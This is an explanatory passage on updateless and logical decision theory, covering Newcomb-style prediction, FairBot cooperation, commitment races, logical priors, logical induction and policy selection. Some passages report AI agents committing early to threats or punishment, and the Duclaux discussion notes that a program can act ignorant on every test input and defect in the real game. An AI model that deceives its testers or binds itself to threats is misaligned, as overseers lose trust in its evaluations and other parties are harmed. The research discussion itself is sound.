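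With the two systems exchanged, the predictor has ZFC with a limit and the agent has Peano arithmetic without one. The predictor's run is now finite, so the agent can find a proof that records all of it. If the forecast is one box, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the forecast is two boxes, the best outcome it can prove is $1,000, from taking both, so it again takes both. The predictor can work through these two cases quickly in ZFC, so it proves that the agent will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque one empty.

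Agent-simulates-predictor problems of this kind don't depend on the particular lengths. *Agent Simulates Predictor Using Second-Level Oracles* restates both cases with oracles of different strengths instead of a length limit, and the same proofs work.

The agent that fails has more time than the predictor but can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. It knows what the forecast is but has no proof that the forecast will be right. The agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, although a program that simply took one box would have got $1,000,000. This is worrying even though someone could argue that such an agent should take both boxes, since it has no reason to trust the predictor.

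One suggested fix is for the agent to decide early. It might find a short proof that the predictor will forecast one box if the agent takes one box, and act on it before reaching the long proof that records the predictor's run. A short deliberation would also be easier for the predictor to follow. Another suggestion is for the agent to prove that relying on any proof longer than some number of characters brings it at most $1,000, and then disregard such proofs. The agent could still generate the long proof, as long as it didn't use it. The existing formal agents have no rule for disregarding proofs and act on whatever proof they find.

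### A strong player against a limited FairBot

The same trap exists in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let the weaker player be FairBot(k), with a proof limit k of a million characters, and assume that this is above the threshold at which Critch's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. The stronger player has time to run FairBot's entire search, however long it takes. Consider two programs it might submit:

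- BestReply runs FairBot, learns its move, and then makes the move that pays most against it.
- Copy runs FairBot, learns its move, and then makes the same move.

BestReply always defects, because defecting gets it 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. No valid proof can show that BestReply cooperates, so FairBot defects and both players get 1.

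Copy and FairBot cooperate. It follows from the two programs that if FairBot finds a proof that Copy cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and then Copy does too. So for every k, if there is a proof of at most k characters that Copy cooperates, then Copy cooperates. This is the condition that the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires. For large enough k, such a proof therefore exists, FairBot finds it, and both players get 2. A record of Copy's run would be far too long for FairBot to read, but the proof uses only the rule that Copy follows.

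When Copy makes its move, it has already computed that FairBot will cooperate, so ignorance of FairBot's move plays no part in its cooperation.

Willingness to cooperate isn't enough if the weaker player can't verify it. Suppose the strong player submits a third program, Digit, which computes a very remote digit of pi and cooperates if the digit is even. The digit is even, but the shortest proof of this is more than a million characters long.

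| Strong player's program | What FairBot can prove within k | Strong player's payoff | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestReply | That it defects | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | That it cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Digit | Neither | 0 | 3 |

The updateless agent that searches for proofs has a similar problem. If its search is limited, it could get an unlimited FairBot to cooperate, because FairBot could find a proof that records the agent's whole run. A FairBot limited to k characters can't find that proof if the agent deliberates for much longer than k. If the agent has time to prove FairBot's move, it is in the same position as BestReply.

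A weaker player that cooperates by default, such as CUPOD(k), would treat Digit better, but it would also reward opponents that conceal their defection, because it cooperates whenever it can't prove that the other player will defect.

This difference decides the match between CUPOD(k) and DUPOC(k), which Critch and colleagues left open and Duclaux and colleagues have since settled for their own proof system. In that system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns one program into the other, so their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail for every k, so DUPOC defects by default and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets 0.

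*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers how a causal decision theorist should view a program that has already proved its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots with different proof-search limits run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, so neither printout can affect the other. From a purely causal point of view, each should print "defect". Critch replies that a FairBot benefits from cooperating through its source code, which the opponent reads before the FairBot has worked out its own move. The same disagreement arises in the twin game, although here the program has a proof of the other's move.

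### When one player moves first

A player can also learn the other's move by watching it. Suppose two similar agents, Leader and Follower, play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Follower sees Leader's move before choosing. Leader can then have an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. If Follower returns cooperation with probability s and always answers defection with defection, cooperating is worth 2s to Leader and defecting is worth 1, so Leader should cooperate if s is above one half. This would be true even if the two agents had nothing in common.

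Follower's choice is harder because, once it has seen Leader cooperate, it gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Its similarity to Leader gives it no further information about a move it has already seen. A causal or evidential Follower therefore defects. A Leader that expects this also defects, and they get 1 each.

An updateless Follower evaluates its policy as it looked before the move. Suppose Leader uses their similarity to forecast Follower's policy and is right with probability r. Leader cooperates if it forecasts that Follower will match its move, and otherwise defects. The two policies are then worth the following to Follower:

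$$\text{match Leader: } 2r+(1-r)=1+r \qquad \text{always defect: } r+3(1-r)=3-2r$$

Matching is better than always defecting if r is above two thirds. With r at 0.9, matching is worth 1.9 and always defecting is worth 1.2. Follower should then cooperate when the other player cooperates, even though it knows it could gain 1 by defecting.

The threshold was three quarters when similar players moved at the same time, so imperfect similarity can be enough in either case. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that an AI system could be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who might predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it would cooperate.

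Additional computing power can undo the updateless Follower's cooperation, as it did for Wei Dai's two agents with unequal computing time. Under the theory, Follower doesn't update on seeing Leader's move, but a Follower that can simulate Leader will derive the move anyway and defect. Leader can't simulate Follower, but it can reason in general terms that a Follower with so much computing time will do this, so it defects too.

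When Dai raised this problem, one participant in the discussion asked why Follower would simulate Leader at all if doing so provokes mutual defection. Dai answered that his theory gave Follower no choice. The part of the agent that estimates the probabilities of logical facts decides whether to run the simulation, and the theory doesn't optimise that part, even though a less accurate estimate might lead to a better outcome. The participant also suggested that Leader's move might depend on Follower's, in which case Follower could derive only a rule, not a definite move. Dai replied that Leader must return a move when its time runs out, and a powerful enough Follower can keep simulating until then.

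### Chicken and the commitment race

If knowing the opponent's move can be a disadvantage, a player may try to ensure that the opponent is the one who knows. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The row driver's payoff comes first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Keep going** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

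A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver then gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so the other driver swerves and the one without a wheel gets 3. But if both throw out their wheels before either has looked, they crash.

Suppose each driver either commits without looking or looks first and responds. Two drivers who both look will both swerve. If the other driver commits with probability c, committing is worth 3(1 − c) and looking is worth c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c. Committing is better when c is below one half, so if both drivers plan to look, each has a reason to commit instead. If each commits half the time, neither gains by changing, but they crash in a quarter of their games and average 1.5 each, less than the 2 each would get if both looked.

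Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises this to any agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the other to give in, and will give in to a credible threat once it learns of one, so it wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. An agent counts as "first", regardless of clock time, if it committed without taking the other's commitment into account and the other did take account of its commitment. Adopting an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to adopt one before they have thought for long.

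A case from Soares and Fallenstein shows how a commitment can protect against a threat. A researcher can read a trading program's source code and predict what it will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays the researcher $100 million, but will release it only if confident of being paid. If the program is a causal agent, it will pay once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A program with a policy of refusing never faces the demand. This protection depends on the researcher predicting the program's response before deciding whether to release the virus. If the researcher had committed to releasing it whatever the program's policy was, and the program refused to pay, both would lose at least $150 million.

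Commitments can also clash when neither side means to bully the other. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Alan and Beth must divide 20 units of a resource, Beth can use at most 10, and they get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives them 10 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alan 13⅓ and Beth 6⅔. If Alan has committed to demanding 13⅓ and Beth to demanding 10, their demands exceed the total by 3⅓. Each will see the other as the bully and carry out the punishment.

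Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not foresee such disasters in time to choose better commitments, because the incentive to commit early applies before they have done the thinking that would make them wise. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each is tempted to end the game early for a private gain, although both would have more if it continued. Agents would be better off as a group if they learnt more before committing, but each can gain by committing sooner. To the objection that harmful threats are rare among people, he replies that software can bind itself more firmly and credibly than a person can, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, and he doesn't estimate how often real agents would meet without having learnt enough about each other.

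### Proposed remedies

One proposal makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Each party then confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others decide. In Chicken, this would be like tying the steering wheels to strings before throwing them out, so that the drivers could see both wheels outside the cars and pull them back in. However, the delay can start a new race over the final decisions, and the parties need a way to enforce the protocol on agents that would rather bind themselves immediately.

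Another remedy is for a driver to commit to swerving if the other driver's program provably swerves, and to driving straight otherwise. An opponent that reads this policy in time does best by swerving and making that easy to prove, which gives both drivers 2. Throwing out the wheel would give the opponent 0. But the policy can't influence an opponent that committed to driving straight before reading it, so both crash. In bargaining, the parties also need compatible ideas of which outcome to reward. Working out what the others consider fair requires thinking about them, which an agent in a commitment race may regard as dangerous.

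*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment, so that the other could not influence it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The revised, more modest claim is that if both sides join the race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal might stop the overlap from escalating into disaster. For Alan and Beth, that would mean losing something over the disputed 3⅓ units without fighting over all 20.

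An agent that computes the other player's move before choosing its own can also lose without any crash. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn what the other will do. This can help establish trust where cooperation needs it. It also resembles giving up payoff to let the *other* player commit, because the simulated player's plan now influences the player who simulated it.

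*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) proves that this can remove the reason to simulate. The theorem applies when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making its own. Suppose the simulator proposes a split of $10, which the simulated player can accept or reject, and rejection leaves both with nothing. The simulated player can plan to reject any offer below $9.99. A simulator that discovers this plan does best by offering $9.99 and keeping a cent. More generally, the simulated player can hold the simulator to the amount the simulator could have guaranteed itself anyway. The simulator then has no reason to spend resources on simulating, so it doesn't, and the cooperation that simulation might have supported is lost.

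### Choosing not to know

Declining to compute a fact makes sense only if the agent would act on the answer and someone else would respond to that. A causal agent loses nothing by simulating the predictor in Newcomb's Problem, because it takes both boxes either way. An updateless agent can lose money by simulating. Suppose the predictor is right with probability d about whether the agent will simulate it and take both boxes, or not simulate it and take one. Simulating then has an expected value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − d) dollars, and not simulating has an expected value of 1,000,000d dollars. Not simulating is better if d is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance.

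An agent that can commit to an action in advance doesn't need to avoid learning what the other player will do. A program instructed to "take one box, whatever the simulation shows" can run the simulation and still get the $1,000,000, just as Copy can run FairBot and still cooperate. Ignorance helps an agent that couldn't otherwise stop itself from using what it learnt.

In Chicken, wearing a blindfold can remove the other driver's reason to throw out their steering wheel, because a driver who can't see that the wheel is missing won't respond to it. This only works if the other driver knows about the blindfold before throwing out the wheel. If they learn of it afterwards, the blindfold has only made a crash more likely. An agent that refuses to look into others' commitments runs the same risk unless the others know that it isn't looking.

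A program's text can make its ignorance of the opponent's move credible. If the text limits the program to a million steps and simulating the opponent would take a billion, a short proof shows that the program won't finish the simulation. This works only if the opponent reads the program that actually runs. Duclaux and colleagues call a deviation undetectable if a player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes. They prove that if both players can always deviate undetectably to any move, the only pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. A promise not to compute the opponent's move therefore isn't credible if the player can secretly restore the calculation.

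Testing a program without reading it leaves this opportunity open, because the program can behave as if it were ignorant on every test input and run the simulation in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues observe that tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. They also define a version of DUPOC for a player that is unsure which program it faces. This version cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α to programs that it can prove would cooperate. With α at 0.9, it will cooperate with an opponent that it considers 95 per cent likely to be one of these programs, and get 0 if the opponent is a disguised defector.

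## A weak agent that writes a stronger successor

A designer can commit a program to an action before the program computes anything, but at that point the designer may know far less than the program will know later. Slepnev raised a problem of this kind at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and described the results in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013). The problem concerns the digit version of counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 if a remote digit of pi is even and otherwise gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid.

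An agent that can't compute the digit should agree to pay, while an agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if a weak agent writes a strong successor, it will write one that pays. A strong agent that refuses therefore differs from the one a weak agent would have written, which Slepnev considers a kind of reflective inconsistency.

The maker could tell its successor to give each parity a probability of one half forever, but that would waste the successor's computing power. Suppose the successor is offered a plain bet that pays $300 if the digit is even and costs $100 if it is odd. By the maker's estimate, a successor with fixed probabilities accepts and earns $100 on average, while one that computes the digit and accepts only if it is even earns $150. Slepnev wanted an agent that would pay Omega regardless of what it knew about the digit, but would still compute the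 digit before betting on it.

### Worlds that cannot exist

Such an agent needs a logical prior from its maker, which must give some probability to statements that are mathematically false. A 2012 proposal starts with every sentence of arithmetic up to some enormous length. A "logical world" labels each of these sentences true or false, in any combination. The proposal removes every world that contradicts one of the first N theorems of Peano arithmetic, where N is also enormous, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability. Some of these are "impossible possible worlds", which contradict a later theorem that the agent hasn't reached.

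With only the two sentences "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd", there are four worlds. A short theorem states that exactly one of the sentences is true, which removes two worlds. If the proof of the digit's parity comes after the first N theorems, the other two worlds remain, each with probability one half.

The agent considers each policy, averages its utility over the worlds in which it follows that policy, and picks the one with the highest average. If a policy has probability 0, the agent follows it immediately, to avoid taking an average over no worlds. This case never arises in practice, because the removals never eliminate the real world, so the policy the agent actually follows has a probability above 0. Every search has a limit, so the agent needs no halting oracle.

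The proposal's weak point is that it gives every world equal probability. Adding the sentence "the digit is a 7" to the example leaves three worlds: the digit is even, it is a 7, or it is odd but not a 7. Each gets one third, although a 7 should get one tenth. Adding a sentence for each of the other digits fixes this case, but in general the probabilities may depend on which sentences the prior covers and how they are worded. The proposal used equal probabilities only for lack of a better idea, and its author would have chosen a different prior for counterfactual mugging.

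### Three attempts at a logical prior

The workshop's first attempt, which Slepnev developed with Paul Christiano and others, adapted a method for choosing a consistent theory at random. The original method goes through all possible axioms in turn. It skips any axiom that the current theory already proves or disproves, and otherwise adds either the axiom or its negation, chosen by a coin toss. To allow theories like "Peano arithmetic, and the digit is odd", the workshop required only that the theory have no *short* proof of a contradiction.

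The process can get stuck. A theory may contain a contradiction that takes a long proof to derive, and adding the next axiom may shorten that proof enough to break the rule. Adding the axiom's negation may do the same, leaving no permitted way to continue. The participants considered going back and adjusting the earlier probabilities, but the probabilities might then have oscillated forever.

The second attempt gave each theory a quality between 0 and 1, the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test. A statement's quality is that of the best theory containing it, and supposing A leads to B if "A and B" has the same quality as A. Omega needs a definition like this to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. But Peano arithmetic remains consistent whether we add the axiom that it is consistent or the axiom that it is not, so both theories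 have quality 1. Supposing Peano arithmetic would therefore lead to both its consistency and its inconsistency.

The third attempt used the lengths of proofs. A spurious proof that an act has bad results is usually longer than the natural proof, because it has to work through the agent's whole computation to show that the agent doesn't take the act. The method therefore draws proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and discards the invalid ones. The probability that an act leads to a payoff u is how often the payoff is u among the remaining proofs of the form "if the agent takes this act, the payoff is …".

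Suppose each extra character halves a proof's chance of being drawn. If the natural proof that cooperating yields 2 has 200 characters, and the shortest spurious proof that it yields 0 has 230, the spurious payoff gets a probability of about one in a billion. Both proofs would be drawn extremely rarely, but only their relative frequency matters.

The same method works in an inconsistent theory. Suppose one theory is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that the digit is even, and the other is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is odd. One of them is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that paying Omega yields a million dollars. But a proof that uses the contradiction must include the calculation of the digit, which makes it so long that the draw almost never produces it, and the short proofs describe a sensible world in which the digit has the wrong parity.

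### Choosing a program instead of an answer

An agent that gives each of these theories a weight of one half and then chooses an answer will pay Omega. It will also accept the plain bet without computing the digit. To prevent this, Slepnev borrowed Wei Dai's idea of choosing the next program to run instead of the next answer to give. He called the resulting algorithm UDT1.5, to avoid using up a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong. It works as follows:

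1. The maker supplies a program U that returns a utility, a list of theories, and a weight for each theory.
2. The agent considers candidate programs B that it might run.
3. For each B, it repeatedly picks a theory at random according to the weights, and then a random valid proof in that theory. It keeps only proofs of the form "if the agent runs B, then U returns u".
4. The frequencies of the different values of u give the expected utility of running B.
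5. The agent runs the best B it has found, passes on any observation it has received, and returns B's answer.

The table gives the expected value of three programs to a maker that thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even. The values hold if Omega forecasts by surgery on the program's calculation of the digit.

| Program | Counterfactual mugging | Plain bet |
|---|---|---|
| Agree without computing the digit | $4,950 | $100 |
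| Refuse without computing the digit | $0 | $0 |
| Compute the digit and agree only if that pays | $0 | $150 |

UDT1.5 therefore runs the first program when it meets Omega and the third when it meets the bookmaker. It isn't ignorant in either game, but its early probabilities determine whether a later calculation should affect its answer.

As a side effect, the formula gives a theory more weight if the relevant proofs in it are shorter. Suppose again that each extra character halves a proof's chance, and that the proofs about paying are seven characters shorter in the "even" theory. That theory then gets 128 times the weight of the other, which puts the probability of "even" above 100/101, so the agent refuses to pay. Slepnev claims only that the algorithm works "given a suitable prior". Computing the expected utility separately in each theory before averaging would avoid the problem.

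Another difficulty came up in the discussion of Abram Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). Suppose the agent searches only short proofs, Omega searches medium-length proofs that can record the agent's whole run, and the digit's parity has only long proofs. The agent can prove that paying yields −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd, but it can't prove what refusing yields. If there were a medium-length proof that the digit is odd, Omega could use it to prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" about any agent, and would reward even those that refuse. The agent can't rule this out, because an agent too weak to find the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to find. It pays only because it can't work out the consequences of refusing.

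### How a market prices an unproved statement

Demski replied that an agent could judge from experience that a digit is hard to compute. Logical induction, an algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues, allows such judgements. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price, in dollars, at which it will buy or sell the share.

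The traders are programs that place orders based on past prices. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which reveals what some of the shares are worth. Each day the algorithm considers a longer list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which their combined orders could earn very little at most, whatever turns out to be true. If many traders would buy a share at 10 cents, the price has to rise until their orders no longer look profitable.

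The algorithm guarantees that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A trader is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Everything else that Garrabrant and colleagues prove about the prices follows from this guarantee.

Suppose the market kept selling shares in "this digit is a 7" for 8 cents each, over an endless series of digits too remote for any trader to compute in time. About one share in ten would pay $1, so a trader who bought one for each digit would gain an average of 2 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The guarantee rules this out, so the price can't stay at 8 cents. It can't stay at 12 cents either, because a trader could then profit by selling. The price settles near 10 cents, and by the same reasoning the price of "this digit is even" settles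 near 50 cents. Once the theorem-proving process reaches a particular digit, the price of each claim about it moves to $0 or $1.

The market also sets prices for statements about long computations and about its own later prices. It can therefore learn something the proof-searching agent didn't know, that the prices of statements about a certain kind of digit usually stay near 50 cents for a long time.

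The guarantee applies only in the long run. An unreasonable price on the tenth day costs the market a limited amount, so it is consistent with the guarantee, which sets no day by which the price of a particular digit will be reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. They consider it theoretically interesting but impractical.

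### An early choice that uses later knowledge

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski turned logical induction into a way of making decisions. An agent that must act on day n uses its prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the day-n prices and returns an action. The agent then runs the policy on the day-n prices.

Suppose the agent must answer Omega on day 10,000 and the market learns on day 1,000 that the digit is even. The table shows what happens if the agent chooses its policy on different days. The day-5 price is an example of the arbitrary prices a market may start with.

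| Day of choice | Probability that the digit is even | Expected value of a policy of paying | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.995 | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| 500 | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| 2,000 | 1 | −$100 | Refuse |

Choosing a policy on day 500 also works for the plain bet. The agent can choose to accept the bet if the day-10,000 price of "even" is above 25 cents, since the bet is favourable above that price. By day 10,000 the price is $0 or $1, so the agent accepts exactly when it will win.

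On day 5 the market may misprice the digit and, worse, give a high probability to the claim that Omega rewards agents who refuse, or to nonsense about what the agent's own program does. An agent that chooses too early therefore misunderstands the game, but if it waits too long, it learns the fact it needed to set aside. The right day also depends on the digit. If the market can settle a digit by day 50, the agent has to choose before then, when the market's other prices may still be unreliable. Demski accepts that an agent has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously if it is to pay Omega over facts that are easier to compute.

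Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it determines which day to use. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo asked why an even earlier stage couldn't decide how to use the early stage. Demski replied that it seemed better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. *Predictable Exploration*, which describes the same two-stage method, notes that any chain of such stages has a first one, and somebody has to decide how early a stage to trust.

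Policy selection also solves Agent Simulates Predictor if the predictor has time to simulate the stage that chooses the policy. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski guesses that the early stage might choose to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the market's probability that the other player will. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the market's estimate is accurate. An opponent that cooperates with probability c, up to 0.99, then gets

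$$2(c+0.01)+(1-c)\;=\;1.02+c,$$

so it gains by cooperating more often. If both players use this policy, each keeps exceeding the other's probability until both always cooperate. This isn't quite an equilibrium, because a player that stops at 0.99 gets 2.01 instead of 2. Demski also expects the outcome to change dramatically if the two players choose their policies at different stages.

One problem that the method probably doesn't solve is Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and occasionally acts at random in order to learn what its options lead to. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of these random experiments. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing ends badly. It will then cross only at random, so the troll will blow up the bridge, and crossing will end badly. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing ends badly, and it stays on its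 side. Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, since the early stage will eventually be advanced enough to find the proof. (Demski had not checked the argument in detail.)

### Commitments that benefit someone else

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes problems by who gains from a commitment. Agent Simulates Predictor is what Demski calls an all-upside case, since an agent that commits to taking one box receives the million itself. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays is worse off, and the gain goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. Demski calls such cases mixed-upside, because whether the gain justifies the loss depends entirely on the prior.

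The agent has to decide exactly which probabilities to keep in mixed-upside cases, but not in all-upside cases, where the commitment is an improvement however the probabilities shift. Demski's example of a mixed-upside case is a game that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega picks a hundred-digit number, asks for $100 if it is not prime, and offers $10,000 if it is. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so a policy of paying loses about $56 on average. Now suppose the agent sees from the last digit that the number isn't divisible by 2 or 5. The number is now two and a half times as likely to be prime, and a policy of paying gains about $10 on average. If the agent then tries 7 and finds that it divides the number, paying is a certain loss. Somebody has to decide how many of these tests the early stage may use, and Demski sees no natural dividing line.

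A commenter objected that an agent offered the chance to modify itself before the game would always choose to pay, so an AI system wouldn't keep a theory that told it to refuse. On this view, there is no point in studying anything less than full updatelessness. Demski answered that reflective consistency and logical uncertainty might be incompatible, in which case researchers would need another way to get what they wanted from reflective consistency.

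### Priors that an agent comes to reject

An early prior may also omit something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a game of Chicken against a predictor that moves first. If the predictor swerves, Alice gets 0 by driving straight. If it drives straight, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by crashing. An ordinary predictor foresees her policy and swerves if she will never swerve, so she commits to driving straight. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and she considers for the first time that some predictors might do this whatever her policy is.

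A closed-minded Alice keeps to her plan and crashes, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given such "crazy" predictors at the beginning. If that probability is p, driving straight is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above one tenth. But an ordinary predictor can exploit her by driving straight just to give her the idea of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that its improved prior recommends. They prefer following the policy, and leave the case of logical facts for later work.

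*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) applies a similar idea to facts the agent had considered all along. In its example, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week because one particular digit of pi is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 a week. The early prior still gives each parity a probability of one half, so the hundredth payment looks as good as the first, and an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to lose confidence in this policy as the weeks go by.

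The early prior can also make an agent ignore the game it is in. Suppose the prior gives a probability of one half to Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on their latest information. An updateless agent on Earth will then refuse to pay Omega in order to earn the lizards' reward, however much evidence it has that the lizards don't exist. Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar situations, and a broad prior contains many such worlds. Demski argues that the usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega assumes their prior already describes Omega's game correctly.

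One remedy Demski considers is for the agent to act only on old information. On day t, it chooses the policy that looks best given everything it had learnt by some earlier day, which advances as t does. If the delay were a year and Omega kept using the same digit, the agent would pay about $5,200 and then stop. If Omega used a new digit every week, the agent would keep paying, because the latest digit would always be too recent to take into account.

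The remedy gives up reflective consistency. At the start, the agent judges the payments after the first year to be worth just as much as the earlier ones, so it would want to remove the rule that will make it stop. Demski replies that this objection assumes the agent should trust its first prior. Someone who had to give an AI system one of two priors, and was unsure which was right, would want the system to find out and switch. Demski presents the remedy as an illustration and doesn't claim that agents ought to follow it.

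*Geometric UDT*, Demski's more definite proposal from 2025, treats hypotheses as parties in a negotiation. Its main example is an AI system that must learn whether people value rainbows or puppies. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and each assigns value to what the system would do both if it were true and if the other were true. In each case, making rainbows is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, and making puppies is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, while finding out what people value and making that has an expected value of 95. An ordinary updateless system therefore makes rainbows even if three seconds of observation would show that people want puppies. In the negotiated version, the puppy hypothesis must get at least what it would get from a system that learns, so the system makes puppies when people want them.

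A commenter thought that rainbows were the right answer if both hypotheses gave equal weight to both cases. The proposal also fails if two hypotheses are exactly opposed. No change can benefit both, so the product of the gains is always zero, and the rule can't identify an improvement for any other hypothesis.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, last edited by Demski in May 2026, describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. This description does not specify which changes to allow. In a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai recalled that UDT, his theory, had looked more like a clear advance before anyone knew how long its problems would remain open. Others think UDT's main recommendations are still largely right, even if nobody has found the correct formal version.

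### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

A weak agent that writes a stronger successor usually can't foresee what the successor will do, since otherwise it could do the same thing itself. It has to base its trust on how the successor decides. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for conditions under which an updateless agent has no reason to modify its later self. They can easily prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once has no such reason, if the world rewards only behaviour and not how the agent thinks. But such an agent has already worked out everything its later self will do, so it doesn't need to trust that later self.

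They also prove a version for an agent that works out each action only when it needs it. This requires stronger assumptions, including that the agent knows how valuable its later choice will be, or overestimates it, without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

Extending these results to logical uncertainty is harder because an agent that has only just begun to compute has what they call a "terrible" prior. They want such an agent to act on better information whenever doing so has no downside. They model this as a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails.

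If Omega forecasts what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, the agent should use them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses the probability is 11/12, so it should refuse. If Omega instead considers what the agent would do across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. In both versions, the agent should take account of a toss exactly when Omega does so in its forecast.

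Demski and colleagues want the same behaviour for calculations but don't yet know how to obtain it. An observation is a definite event, while an agent that thinks for longer gradually changes many probabilities. A policy that covers every possible list of these probabilities would need a sentence describing each list, and such a sentence is far longer than any to which the agent has so far assigned a probability. They outline a way round this difficulty and conjecture that further conditions on the probabilities would solve the rest.

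### Updating on every calculation

Critics doubt that there is a general rule for which facts an agent should set aside. Knowing any fact it could compute may help in some situations and destroy a valuable commitment in others. If an agent knew that a digit of pi would matter only in a quiz and in Omega's game, it could plan for both, as UDT1.5 does, but usually it can't list the situations in advance. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't help either. Other players can still influence that decision if it depends on what the agent has learnt, and otherwise the decision is fixed by the early prior.

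Defenders point out that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wished. But those wishes may not be sensible. Two updateless agents with different priors may also adopt clashing policies, as in a commitment race.

The main alternative is an agent that sets aside its observations but always acts on its calculations, so it refuses to pay Omega when the offer depends on a digit of pi. One objection is that no sharp line separates observation from calculation, a point that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of logic and truths about the world. Supporters answer that a designer can draw the line in the program, by specifying which inputs come from outside and treating everything the program does with them as calculation.

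A second objection is that bargaining may regularly produce situations structured like Omega's game, because an agent that has worked out its opponent's strategy can no longer commit without regard to it. Supporters have asked for a realistic example in which ignoring calculations helps, since they think the cases described so far mostly show updateless agents rushing into terrible commitments.

Agent Simulates Predictor is the hardest standard case for this design, because the agent acts on its simulation and gets only $1,000. It could avoid this by binding itself, but only before it runs the simulation, while it still regards the forecast as depending on its choice. It would also need to have thought long enough to recognise the game and choose a good commitment, so it would face the same timing question as an agent that uses policy selection.
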